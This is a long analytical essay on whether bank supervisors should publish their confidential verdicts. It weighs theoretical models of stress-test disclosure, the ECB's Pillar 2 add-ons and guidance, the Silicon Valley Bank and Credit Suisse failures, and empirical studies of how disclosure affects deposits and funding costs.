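American officials recently made a version of the candour argument to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They said that without the current confidentiality rules, banks might not volunteer the sensitive data that the Basel Committee uses to estimate the effect of new standards. Under those rules, analysts who use the data must sign an agreement to keep it confidential even after the study ends, to leave it on the premises of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, and not to use it for their own agencies'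 purposes. The officials' comments appear in GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026), which is mainly about how the Committee's American members keep records of their work there.

This is weak support for keeping examinations confidential. It is the opinion of officials defending the rules they work under, and it concerns data that banks are free to withhold, whereas an examiner can demand a bank's records. But that power works better on documents than on people, because it is much harder to order a risk manager to mention a worry she has not yet written down.

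The officials also told GAO that confidentiality encourages open and honest dialogue among the Committee's members. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that American participation in the Committee comes with little public rationale or analysis, according to the Wharton Initiative on Financial Policy and Regulation's *US Participation in the Basel Committee and the Issue of Transparency*.

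The Committee assesses how closely each member's rules match the Basel standards, sometimes using non-public data from banks, and publishes a report with grades but without that data. It assessed the United States five times between 2014 and 2023, with a confidentiality agreement to protect the data. This only partly answers Prescott, because the grades are for a country's rules and no individual bank has to fear the market's reaction to them.

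Supervision can also reduce candour even when its findings stay confidential. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) studies a regulator that relies on banks' own risk models. A bank can build several models and choose which to show. If the regulator monitors the bank to find the others, the bank produces less information.

Publication may change what banks do as well as what they report. Goldstein and Sapra apply a model in which a bank chooses between loans that pay early and loans that are worth more but pay later. If the bank must publish its results every period, it may choose the less valuable loans to look good sooner. This happens only if outsiders can see neither which loans the bank chose nor how profitable they are, and if enough shareholders plan to sell early. In a laboratory experiment by Bhojraj and Libby, experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when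 they faced strong pressure from share prices and had to report more often.

### Insurance works only while nobody knows who will lose

Banks hold deposits with each other so that a bank facing sudden withdrawals can draw on one that isn't. This is a form of insurance, and nobody can insure against a loss that everyone already knows about. Early disclosure can therefore make people worse off by ending their chance to share risk. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who pointed it out in 1971.

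Suppose one of two banks will lose 10, nobody knows which, and each can survive a loss of 6. If they agree in advance to split the loss, each loses 5 and both survive. If the supervisor reveals which bank will lose before they agree, the other has no reason to share. Nobody else will insure the unlucky bank either, so it loses the full 10 and fails. The disclosure causes a failure that sharing would have prevented, even though the supervisor's information was correct and the total loss was the same.

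The example depends on several assumptions. If the banks had already signed a binding agreement when the supervisor spoke, the announcement would have done no harm. If the loss were 14, splitting it would leave each bank with 7 and both would fail, so secrecy would have no useful insurance to protect. If one bank already knew it was the unlucky one, its eagerness to insure would look suspicious. And if careful lending could have prevented the loss, insurance would have given both banks less reason to be careful.

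*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models how much a supervisor should reveal. Each bank owns an asset whose value is partly predictable and partly random. The supervisor can see the predictable part, but buyers can't. A bank suffers an extra loss if it ends up with less than a critical amount, perhaps because its creditors run or because it can't fund a profitable project. It can avoid this risk by selling the asset at a fixed price. Buyers pay the average value of the assets held by all the banks that look the same to them.

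For example, there might be three equally common kinds of bank, with assets worth 120, 80 and 40 on average. The critical amount is 100, and the banks do not know which kind they are.

| What the supervisor publishes | Price that buyers would pay | Banks sure of having at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 for any bank | None |
| The value for each bank | 120, 80 or 40 | The 120 bank |
| A pass for the 120 and 80 banks, a fail for the 40 bank | 100 for a pass, 40 for a fail | The 120 and 80 banks |

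A bank that cannot get 100 for its asset keeps it and hopes for a good outcome. In this example, partial disclosure protects two kinds of bank, compared with one under full disclosure and none without disclosure.

The best disclosure policy depends on the average bank. If the average is at or above the critical amount, disclosing nothing is enough, because every bank can sell at a safe price. If the average is below that amount, only partial disclosure achieves the best result. Full disclosure does equally well only if every bank is at or above the critical amount, because then no bank needs protection.

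When the supervisor can't pass every weak bank, it should weigh how much each one gains from a pass against how much of the strong bank's surplus it uses up. The bank at 80 uses up 20, while the bank at 40 would use up 60. The weaker bank gains more because it is more likely to fall short on its own, but passing it leaves less surplus for passing others. If the random part of the asset's value is normally distributed, the supervisor should pass the stronger of the weak banks first. With some other distributions, it should pass the weakest banks and fail those in the middle.

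The case for secrecy is weaker when banks know something about their own quality, as they usually do. The 120 bank will then sell for 100 only if avoiding the risk of falling short is worth at least 20 to it. The supervisor may therefore have to give strong banks a separate, higher grade, which reveals more to the market. Goldstein and Leitner also consider a supervisor that cannot assign grades at random and must leave stronger banks better off than weaker ones. In some such cases, no other policy does as well as full disclosure.

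The calculation also ignores that a weak bank selling at the average price does not pay for its own risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) makes a related complaint about supervision in general, that opacity interferes with the pricing of risk. Goldstein and Leitner assume through most of their analysis that a bank cannot change what the supervisor sees. That is reasonable over a few weeks in a crisis, but over ten years a bank that expects the supervisor to hide its weakness has less reason to fix it.

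### Supervisors may soften verdicts that move markets

Suppose the Ohio lender's examiner is undecided between a 3 and a 4. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014), a bank rated 3 gets closer scrutiny, and one rated 4 may have to tighten its controls on lending or raise capital. If the agency published the rating, a 4 might also set off withdrawals that the agency would have to deal with, so a 3 would be the easier choice. The rating would then be less useful to both the public and the agency, which relies on it to decide where to send its examiners.

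Goldstein and Leitner avoid this problem by assuming that the supervisor commits to a disclosure rule before it sees the banks. Without that commitment, the supervisor in the three-bank example would be tempted to give the 40 bank a pass too once it knows which bank is which, since buyers are paying 100 for any bank that has one. If buyers expect this, they will pay only 80 for a bank with a pass, the same as if the supervisor had published nothing, and no bank can get a safe price.

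In the model by Bouvard and his co-authors, a supervisor that knows more than creditors about the whole banking system may withhold bank-level results in bad times, when publishing them would do the most good. It may do so because creditors would read the decision to publish as bad news about the system.

Some leniency in stress tests may be sensible. Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, find that the best stress test is coarse and lenient when market prices also discipline banks. Traders have a reason to look for bad banks that passed by mistake, so the market can help correct that error, but it does not correct the error of failing a good bank. This supports designing an easier test and applying it honestly, not quietly raising a grade to avoid trouble.

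The main reply is that publication can make supervisors more honest, because fewer people notice when a supervisor is lenient in private. Goldstein and Sapra argue that outsiders can hold a supervisor to account for a published test even if the results contain nothing new. They suggest this is a large part of why the American test of 2009 succeeded, since the agencies had announced in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. The European tests of 2010, by contrast, did little to improve their supervisors' reputation.

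Prescott and Slivinski recognise that publication might force a supervisor to act early on a weak bank. They add that the supervisor has its own reasons to slant what it publishes, and they suggest auditing its work after a bank fails. The theory does not establish which pressure is stronger. That probably depends on how far the supervisor has committed itself in advance and on whether it has the money and legal powers to deal with a bank that fails the test.

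### When partial disclosure beats both extremes

A supervisor can reveal part of what it knows by giving coarse grades, as in the three-bank example, or by publishing system-wide totals that don't name banks. Goldstein and Sapra favour totals when the aim is the stability of the system. Errors about individual banks largely cancel out in a total, and no bank can improve it much by making its own accounts look better. Banks also have less reason to withhold information, and weak banks can still find insurance.

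Publishing totals also helps supervisors learn from market prices. In November 2008 the American government arranged guarantees on up to $306 billion of Citigroup's assets, days after the bank's share price fell steeply. Prices are useful to supervisors because traders do their own research and bet on it. If a supervisor publishes what traders are already investigating, they gain less from their research and prices may become less informative. Publishing what they can't find out makes trading less risky, which encourages them to use what they do know. A supervisor that wants to learn from the market should therefore publish mainly what outsiders can't discover. Totals suit this purpose because the supervisor usually knows more than outsiders do about the system as a whole.

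Publishing only totals, however, puts no pressure on any particular bank. An investor in the Ohio lender would learn nothing about it from an average for all American banks. Goldstein and Sapra accept that a supervisor may have to publish results for individual banks to create that pressure, especially in a crisis. In that case, they would want the results to be as precise as possible and to come with details of each bank's exposures and a credible plan for any bank in trouble.

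One argument against publishing the full stress-test model is that banks could prepare for the test instead of managing their risks, and might all come to rely on the same model. The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal would nonetheless publish its equations and coefficients. Leitner and Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, agree that revealing a model invites gaming, but they point out that secrecy may lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they do not understand. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier, but revealing part of the model may still be better if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

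The right amount of disclosure may also change with the economy. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Committee Releases Study on Capital Regulation* recommends publishing only aggregate stress-test results in normal times. The same committee commissioned an earlier version of Goldstein and Sapra's survey, so its recommendation is not independent support for their argument. The Federal Reserve at first varied its disclosure in a similar way, publishing bank-level results in the crisis of 2009 and less detail two years later.

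If a supervisor publishes bank-level results only in bad times, publishing them signals trouble. The supervisor can avoid this by publishing on a fixed schedule, but if the models are right, that will cause some unnecessary runs in good times. The United States chose regular publication in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

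## The case for publishing the supervisor's verdict

The examiner who rated the Ohio lender 4 has read its loan files and questioned its managers. Investors who buy its bonds have done neither, and American law keeps the examiner's conclusion from them. Defenders of secrecy worry about how these investors would react to the rating, but advocates of disclosure worry that, without it, they already lend to the bank on the wrong terms.

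Andrea Enria, one of the best-placed advocates, was himself a supervisor. He argued for more disclosure as chair of the European Banking Authority and then, from 2019, as chair of ECB banking supervision.

### Pricing a bank without the best-informed opinion

In *The case for more transparency in prudential supervision*, Enria (2020) pointed out that banks are more opaque than other businesses. Managers know far more about a bank's condition than its owners, creditors and depositors do. Supervisors overcome much of this opacity, and Enria thought they should share their conclusions so that investors could form their own views with better information.

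When a supervisor keeps its verdict confidential, sound banks can end up subsidising weak ones. In a hypothetical example, ten banks publish almost identical accounts, and each has sold €1 billion of bonds. The supervisor knows that eight of them have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and two have a 10% chance. Bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a failure. Investors can't tell the banks apart, so they charge all ten for the average risk of 2.8%, which comes to 1.68% a year in extra interest. The fair charge would be 0.6% for a sound bank and 6% for a weak one. Each sound bank therefore overpays by €10.8 million a year, and each weak bank underpays by €43.2 million and can borrow cheaply to take more risk.

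Investors also have a more practical use for the add-on. A bank with a higher add-on may have to issue more capital, which leaves more investors sharing the same cash flows. Before the ECB released the figures, *Regulators must lead by example on transparency*, an editorial in the capital-markets publication GlobalCapital, complained that bank treasurers knew their add-ons while the investors they had to sell securities to did not.

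This argument depends on the best-informed assessor also being right. If the supervisor in the example mistook a weak bank for a sound one, investors who trusted the verdict would charge the bank 0.6% instead of 1.68% and would be worse off than if the supervisor had said nothing. Enria conceded that people process information badly, especially about risk, and that supervisors must explain whatever they publish.

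### The add-on decides when payments stop

Investors have had a more direct interest in the supervisor's decisions since the financial crisis because of two changes, the capital distribution constraint and "bail-in", which makes a failing bank's investors bear losses that taxpayers might once have covered. Given these changes, Enria (2018), in *What we have learnt from EU-wide stress tests*, thought it untenable to give markets only part of the information.

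Suppose two banks each have a CET1 ratio of 8.9% and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, but one has an add-on of 1.2% and the other an add-on of 0.2%. Under the same simplified rules as before, the limits apply to the first bank once it loses more than €0.7 billion, and to the second once it loses more than €1.7 billion. If the limits can stop coupon payments on the banks' bonds, investors should demand more interest from the first bank. But investors who don't know the add-ons would see the two bonds as equally safe.

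European securities law leads to much the same conclusion. The *MAR Guidelines* (2022) of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explain how the Market Abuse Regulation applies to add-ons. ESMA expects a P2R, the binding add-on, to count as inside information in all but a very limited number of cases. A bank must check whether its P2R is non-public, precise and directly about the bank, and whether it would move the price of the bank's securities, which ESMA thinks highly likely. A bank should not rule out a price effect just because it already has more capital than the P2R requires.

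Whether guidance also counts depends on how far the bank falls short of it, whether the bank will have to act and how soon. ESMA expects guidance to move prices if the bank would need to raise capital or if the guidance differs from what the market expects.

The bank's best answer is that a verdict should be final before anyone publishes it. European banks have a right to be heard on a draft decision, and investors might trade on a figure that the supervisor later changes. The 2022 guidelines let banks delay disclosure for this reason. Since 5 June 2026, EU law has gone further by generally requiring companies to announce only the final outcome of a drawn-out process. ESMA's *MAR Guidelines on delay in the disclosure of inside information* (2026), a consultation paper, would therefore drop the provision for draft decisions but keep the passages on add-ons and guidance. ESMA expects to publish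 the final version in the last quarter of 2026. A bank must still disclose inside information promptly if it leaks.

The answer affects when to publish more than whether to publish, because the final add-on still becomes public. A more serious limit is that this argument covers only verdicts that affect payments or prices. It gives a bondholder no general right to read an examination report, and the Market Abuse Regulation does not help the creditors of a bank with no traded securities.

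### The dispute over guidance

The ECB first split its capital demands into a binding add-on and non-binding guidance in its 2016 review. Danièle Nouy, Enria's predecessor at the ECB, told a member of the European Parliament that a bank missing its guidance would face closer supervision and measures to restore its capital. Investors therefore had good reason to want to know a bank's guidance figure, even though missing it would not automatically stop a dividend.

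In January 2017, according to GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2*, only two banks, UniCredit of Italy and KBC of Belgium, had disclosed their guidance. Each bank's guidance seemed to equal the previous year's total Pillar 2 demand minus the new binding add-on. Investors could try the same subtraction for other banks. If a bank's earlier demand was 2.5% and its new add-on was 1.5%, they might guess that its guidance was 1%.

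Investors might also guess wrong. Schwartz (2017), in *The Overlooked Merits of Bank Disclosure*, notes that investors can mark down the securities of a bank with relatively high guidance because they assume that supervisors have found something bad. If they wrongly suspect a bank of having high guidance, they can mark down its securities for a verdict that no supervisor has reached. Partial official disclosure can make this worse. In January 2020 the ECB confirmed that it had asked two banks to take remedial action to meet their guidance, as GlobalCapital's *ECB* reported. An investor who knew how many banks were involved but not which ones would have had reason to suspect any bank with thin capital.

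Enria had proposed in 2018 that European supervisors publish the stress-test results, the add-on and the guidance together. The European Banking Authority published more than 17,200 figures for each bank in that year's stress test, but investors couldn't tell what supervisors would do about the results. American supervisors announced the consequences with the results or within a few weeks. GlobalCapital's *Enria is right — P2G has been in the dark for too long* supported the proposal and argued that secrecy only encouraged funds to guess.

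After joining the ECB, Enria published the binding add-ons but not the guidance. In February 2020 he said he personally favoured publishing it too, but that the idea remained very controversial and needed an open debate. The ECB still publishes only the average guidance, which fell from 1.3% to 1.1% in the 2025 review, according to the consultancy iason.

Enria also reported his opponents' best objection, that markets might treat guidance as a hard minimum. If investors sold the hypothetical bank's shares whenever its CET1 ratio dropped below 9.2%, the level that includes its guidance, the bank might cut lending in a recession to stay above it. It would then have a higher minimum and no usable buffer. GlobalCapital suggested that secrecy also lets supervisors adjust their demands from year to year, and help a struggling bank without frightening the market or losing credibility.

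The objection is serious, but secrecy protects the buffer only if investors don't guess at the guidance, and they do. Disclosure also tends to signal trouble under the present rules, because ESMA's guidelines are most likely to require a bank to announce its guidance when the bank is well short of it or when the figure will surprise the market. If every bank published its guidance every year, investors could infer nothing from the announcement alone. Enria seems to have the better case on this point, although the ECB has not tested it.

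### Silicon Valley Bank

Secrecy can also hide forbearance, a supervisor's failure to act on a weakness it knows about. The supervisor may hope that the bank will recover, or may want to avoid a fight. If outsiders can't see what it found, they can't ask why it did nothing. After two banks failed in March 2023, the authorities released some of their records, so outsiders can check for forbearance in at least those two cases.

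Silicon Valley Bank was a Californian bank whose depositors were mainly technology and venture capital companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, its supervisor, found weaknesses in its liquidity and management practices as early as 2018, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*. The bank's ratings barely reflected these weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of the bank's failure, records a management rating of 2, or "satisfactory", for 2018, 2019 and 2020. Yet examiners told the bank in March 2019 that its risk management still needed significant work.

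The bank grew quickly, and in 2021 it passed $100 billion in assets and came under a new team of examiners. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SVBFG Liquidity Planning Target Supervisory Letter* (2021), dated 2 November, they raised concerns with the chief executive, Greg Becker, about the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency, its liquidity stress tests and its grouping of deposits, among other things. Six liquidity findings from that day were still open when the bank failed 16 months later.

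Supervisors were slow to follow up. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems, over its information technology. The Federal Reserve found that they dropped it because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. Examiners delayed the 2021 ratings, partly to study the causes of problems they had already identified, and presented the ratings to the board in July 2022. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SVBFG and SVB 2021 Supervisory Ratings Letter* (2022) made the ratings formal on 17 August, downgrading the bank's governance but leaving its liquidity at 2. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*, the Federal Reserve later conceded that the 2021 findings would have supported a significant downgrade of liquidity too.

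In November 2022 examiners criticised how the bank modelled its interest-rate risk and put off its next ratings until early 2023, according to their letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022). The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that by January staff had agreed to downgrade the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*.

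The Federal Reserve did not release these letters to the public until 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the failure. According to its *Preface* (2023), it released them because the events were exceptional.

The review supports the charge of forbearance. One of its main conclusions, announced by the Federal Reserve (2023), was that supervisors identified weaknesses but did not do enough to get the bank to fix them. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Federal Reserve OIG (2023), a separate review by the Fed's inspector general, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but did not downgrade the bank's composite rating until August 2022.

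The Federal Reserve also grades its own regional supervisors. From 2019 to 2022 it rated the San Francisco programmes "strong" or "effective" every year, and in 2022 it gave the large-bank programme, which covered Silicon Valley Bank, the higher grade. Outsiders could not see the findings that might have led them to disagree. This supports the case for publication more strongly than the slow downgrades do, because it suggests that internal checks on the supervisor also failed.

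Publishing only the ratings, however, would probably have done harm until August 2022. Investors would have seen an official 2 for management and might have trusted the bank more, while the bad news stayed in the letters. A supervisor that expected outsiders to read its ratings might have set them more honestly, or it might have softened the letters to match the ratings.

A published downgrade in August 2022 would have given the bank's creditors almost seven months' notice. They might have pressed it to raise capital while it still could, or withdrawn their money in August instead of March. We can't tell from the failure which they would have done. According to the inspector general, the bank's poor communication of a plan to raise capital, together with other market events, led to the fatal withdrawals. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the covering letter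 to the Federal Reserve (2023) review that concern about the bank's solvency lay behind the run. Bad news can clearly cause a run, but earlier news might have come when the bank's problems were easier to fix.

Federal Reserve staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with hindsight, as they acknowledged. It also covers only one failure. When a supervisor privately gets a bank to fix its problems, the public doesn't see the file, so nobody can use this case to estimate how often private supervision fails.

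### Credit Suisse

The charge of forbearance fits the Swiss case less well. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act. It classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical. According to FINMA (2023), it also imposed extra capital and liquidity measures, intervened in governance and pay, and restricted some of the bank's business. In summer 2022 it asked the bank to prepare for a crisis, for example by arranging to sell parts of the business, and later to prepare for a sale of the whole bank. UBS rescued Credit Suisse in March 2023.

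FINMA published this account in December 2023, nine months later. In its full report, it adds that since 2012 it had opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank. FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers, though it was judging its own work and asking for more powers at the time. Still, the record suggests that FINMA did make demands of the bank, but that they had too little effect.

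Investors would have had no warning from Credit Suisse's headline figures. The bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, Investment Executive reported, but rapid withdrawals brought it down. A favourable official assessment could also have misled investors. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), a FINMA study gave the bank full marks for its resolution planning, the preparations for handling its failure, only months before the rescue. FINMA released the study after the rescue and stressed that it covered the earlier period.

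FINMA has since asked for the option to publish information on its enforcement work, as Banking Dive reported. FINMA (2024) later listed more active public communication, fines and earlier intervention among the tools it lacked compared with its foreign peers. A bank's managers may find a private demand easier to ignore than one their investors can read. But if FINMA had announced in summer 2022 that Credit Suisse should prepare to sell parts of its business, the bank's clients might have left then. FINMA's report cannot show whether publicity would have forced the bank to fix its problems or started the run sooner.

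### The number, the reasons and the evidence

Advocates of disclosure differ on what should be published. Enria mainly wanted the figures for each bank. He accepted that some information about a bank was too sensitive to release, and he asked supervisors to say more about their policies and what drives their decisions. Banks have asked for more of the reasoning. In *ECB’s stress capital buffer still a ‘black box’*, they complain that the ECB's method for setting guidance leaves supervisors too much discretion.

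Schwartz reports that in 2016 Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, urged the Bank of England to disclose more about large banks' internal risk models, which are part of the evidence underlying a supervisor's verdict. He argued that the case for disclosure had become stronger as supervision grew more intrusive and complex.

| What could be published | Example for the hypothetical bank | Who asks for it |
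|---|---|---|
| The number, or another verdict | An add-on of 1.2% and guidance of 1.0% | Enria and GlobalCapital; FINMA for enforcement |
| The reasons | How much of the add-on reflects concentrated lending and how much reflects weak controls | Banks, for the ECB's guidance |
| The underlying evidence | Loan files, risk-model results and examiners' notes | Tyrie, for risk models |

A bondholder who wants to know when a coupon might stop needs only the size of the bank's capital add-on. An investor comparing two banks with the same add-on would also want the reasons for it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory rating was still satisfactory before August 2022, so an outsider would have needed to read the examiners' letters to detect forbearance.

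A supervisor could expose delay without publishing the letters by listing how many findings each bank has open, on what general subject and since when. At the start of 2023, such a list would have shown anyone who read it, including depositors, that Silicon Valley Bank had six liquidity findings that were already more than a year old.

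## What studies found when bank supervisors disclosed more

In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish its enforcement orders against individual banks. Only 57 of the 768 letters it received supported the plan. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and the plan stalled. In 1989 Congress required the federal regulators to publish their final orders, so researchers could then check whether publication did cause runs.

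More evidence came from Europe from 2017, as euro-area banks and then the ECB published the binding add-on. Studies of these two changes offer evidence on whether publication starts runs, helps investors price a bank, or changes how banks and supervisors behave. It is harder to establish whether anyone reads Pillar 3 reports.

### Deposits after a published order

Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compared American banks that received orders before the law changed in August 1989 with banks that received them afterwards. The earlier orders were secret, and the researchers' freedom-of-information requests to the FDIC and the National Archives failed, so they used termination documents instead. A regulator publishes one of these when it lifts an order, naming the bank and giving the date and type of the original order. An order imposed secretly in 1987 and lifted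 in 1990 could therefore be identified from the 1990 document.

One commercial database held 193 such documents. Some secret orders were bound to be missing, because regulators had lifted them before August 1989. Kleymenova and Tomy therefore used only orders from the last four years of secrecy, reasoning that banks and regulators take two to four years on average to resolve an order. They also kept only severe orders, such as those to stop an unsafe practice.

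Deposits at banks under public orders fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to those at banks under secret orders. A bank with $500 million of deposits would therefore lose an extra $16 million to $35 million. Uninsured deposits, which customers can lose if the bank fails, also fell substantially. These outflows are painful, but on average they were much smaller than the runs that banks had predicted in 1985, although the average could hide runs at a few banks.

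The results on bank failure are more worrying. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021), a later version of the study, reports that banks failed faster once orders were public, even though their capital ratios and asset quality improved. *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a Chicago Booth research roundup that covers a July 2020 draft, reports that banks under public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail and failed nearly nine months earlier.

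Publication may have caused some of these banks to fail by frightening their uninsured depositors. But regulators may also close a hopeless bank sooner when their order against it is public, which would be a benefit if the bank would otherwise have kept losing money. The failure figures alone don't distinguish between these two effects.

The method for finding secret orders could also exaggerate the difference. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would be missing from the sample, because it had no order left for a regulator to terminate after August 1989, while a bank that received a public order in 1992 and failed in 1994 would be included. The secret group therefore over-represents survivors, and the four-year limit reduces this problem without removing it. The savings and loan crisis, which was under way when the law changed, could also have affected the results.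 Kleymenova and Tomy tested for its influence and say that their results hold.

Two other studies cited by Kleymenova and Tomy support the finding on deposits. Anbil found that when the authorities revealed during the Great Depression which banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks short of cash, depositors withdrew their money. Chen and colleagues found that uninsured deposits are more sensitive to a bank's performance when the bank is more transparent.

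For the European add-on (P2R), the closest thing to a test for runs is in an appendix, where Beyer and Dautović tried to show that banks that disclosed their P2R were comparable with banks that did not. They checked a long list of balance-sheet items and controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, so they were in effect testing whether a bank looked different in the quarters when it disclosed. Household deposits as a share of total assets showed no detectable difference. Company deposits were lower by about 0.7% of total assets in the strictest version of the check, but that result was only weakly significant and did not appear in the other two versions.

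Quarterly data would miss a run that lasted a week and then reversed. A P2R is also much milder news than an American order, because large euro-area banks routinely have one, whereas an order singles out a bank in trouble. The fear of withdrawals is therefore well founded when supervisors disclose that a particular bank is in serious difficulty, and uninsured deposits leave first. There is little sign so far that disclosing routine capital add-ons leads to withdrawals.

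### What disclosure did to funding costs

Beyer and Dautović mainly examined whether banks that published their P2R borrowed more cheaply. They recorded by hand which euro-area banks had done so between 2017 and 2020, and matched this to confidential supervisory data. Their main comparison covers 118 banks and 1,190 quarterly observations. They measured funding cost as annualised interest expenses divided by total liabilities, so it includes interest on deposits as well as bonds.

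In a simple comparison, disclosing banks paid 1.22% and the others paid 1.31%, a gap that could easily be chance. But the two groups were very different. The disclosing banks were typically about three times as large and relied less on overnight deposits. All the global systemically important banks disclosed, compared with a quarter of custodian banks, which look after securities for investors.

The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself over time, adjusting for conditions in its country each quarter. The estimate depends mostly on banks that switched from secrecy to disclosure. Dutch banks all disclosed, so they provide no evidence about the difference. The result also depends a good deal on what else the model includes.

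| What the model allows for | Estimated saving from disclosure | Share of the non-disclosing banks' average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits of each bank, and conditions in its country | 0.29 points | 22.2% |
| The above, plus size, deposits, bad loans, margins, capital and liquidity | 0.15 points | 11.5% |
| The above, plus the level of the P2R (saving at the average P2R) | 0.19 points | 14.5% |
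| The above, plus each bank's own trend over time | 0.08 points | 6.1% |
| The above, plus the bank's funding cost in the previous quarter | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |

The headline figure is the 11.5%. For a bank with €100 billion of liabilities, it amounts to about €150 million a year.

The 6.1% is probably the better estimate. If a bank's funding costs were already falling faster than its rivals' before it disclosed, a model without trends counts the whole fall as an effect of disclosure. Beyer and Dautović write that models should, as a rule, include such trends. Adding them cuts the estimated saving for the €100 billion bank to about €80 million. The last row of the table is a stricter test, because a bank's funding cost changes so slowly that the previous quarter's figure explains most of this quarter's.

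The other headline figure is a 31.1% saving for the safest quartile, meaning banks with a P2R below 1.5% of risk-weighted assets. It comes from the model with trends, so the figure to set beside it is 6.1%, not 11.5%. Without trends, the safest quartile's saving is 54%. In the model with trends, the estimated saving in percentage points is

0.408 − 0.155 × P2R

At a P2R of 1.5%, the formula gives a saving of 0.18 points, or about 13% of the average non-disclosing bank's cost. For a bank with no P2R, it gives roughly 31%. The percentage could be higher if the safest banks' funding was already much cheaper than average, but Beyer and Dautović do not show how they derived 31.1% from the formula. The finding that safe banks gained more than average is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

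Among banks that did not disclose their add-ons, those with higher ones paid less for funding. Each extra point of P2R was associated with a funding cost about 0.2 points lower, whereas investors who knew and cared about the supervisor's opinion would have charged these banks more. This is the hidden subsidy that advocates of disclosure complain about, and it is stronger than their argument requires.

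The discount for risky banks largely disappeared among those that disclosed. An extra point of P2R was associated with a cost 0.03 points higher in the model without trends, but still 0.06 points lower in the model with trends. Beyer and Dautović conclude that disclosure lets markets tell safe banks from risky ones. Their coefficients are stronger evidence that disclosure removed most of an odd advantage for risky banks than that it made those banks pay a premium. In the model without trends, disclosure is associated with higher costs only for banks with a P2R above about 4.1%, roughly twice the average.

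There is little evidence that the banks choosing to disclose were those with good verdicts, which would have borrowed cheaply anyway. Banks that disclosed had almost the same distribution of P2Rs as those that didn't, and securities law required many listed banks to disclose. The results also held when the researchers excluded custodians, consumer lenders and other specialised banks. A bank might still have timed its disclosure for some other reason, for instance because it was about to sell bonds and was trying to attract investors in several ways at once.

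The study provides little evidence about the ECB's decision to publish every bank's figures in January 2020. Beyer and Dautović write that they ended their data in the first quarter of that year to exclude the pandemic, although their table notes give the last quarter. They therefore mostly measured disclosure by individual banks, some of it voluntary. A bank that volunteers its figure may look confident and can look better than rivals that stay silent, but it loses both advantages once the ECB publishes every bank's figure.

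The researchers work for the ECB and were assessing its own policy. They thank Andrea Enria, who introduced the policy, for his comments. Most outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the data are confidential. This doesn't make the result wrong, but an independent replication would be very valuable.

Nordine Abidi and three co-authors did study the January 2020 disclosure, and they describe their work in *The Bright Side of Transparency* on Oxford Law Blogs. The ECB's list gave new information on only about 30 banks, because most of the others had already disclosed their P2R. The researchers compared the ECB's view of each bank, as shown by its P2R, with that of private credit rating agencies, and they call the difference a rating gap.

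For newly transparent banks, a positive gap was associated with higher bond prices. More investors, especially foreign ones, bought the banks' debt, and holdings became less concentrated. The price rise suggests that a positive gap means the ECB thought better of a bank than the agencies did. If so, investors learned something from the ECB that the agencies had not told them. The rise in foreign holdings fits this explanation, because foreign investors probably knew less about the banks beforehand.

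In their summary, Abidi and his co-authors give the direction of these effects but not their size, so a reader cannot tell whether they were large enough to matter to a bank. The pandemic also reached European markets within weeks of the ECB's publication, and foreign investors had many other reasons to move their money in 2020.

Older work is less direct. In a 1999 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Jordan, Peek and Rosengren studied greater disclosure during an American banking crisis. Beyer and Dautović cite the paper as evidence that transparency improves market discipline. They also cite Ellahie, who used the gap between the buying and selling prices of banks' bonds to judge whether publication of the 2011 European stress test helped investors tell strong banks from weak ones. They describe this study as an exception in a literature that has mostly examined risk-taking. In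 a 2018 review for the European Parliament, Huizinga concluded that too little supervisory information was public at the time to show whether disclosure had improved market discipline.

Together, the European studies make it likely that the add-on contains information investors lack and will use. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and an 11.5% saving is near the top of the plausible range.

### Tougher supervisors and longer orders

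Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found in the published version of *Observing Enforcement* that American bank regulators issued more formal orders, and issued them sooner, after a 1989 change required them to publish the orders. The effect was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, a pattern that a nationwide cause such as the savings and loan crisis would not obviously produce. These results suggest that, at least for formal orders, publication does not make supervisors soften verdicts that might move markets, which is what defenders of confidentiality worry about.

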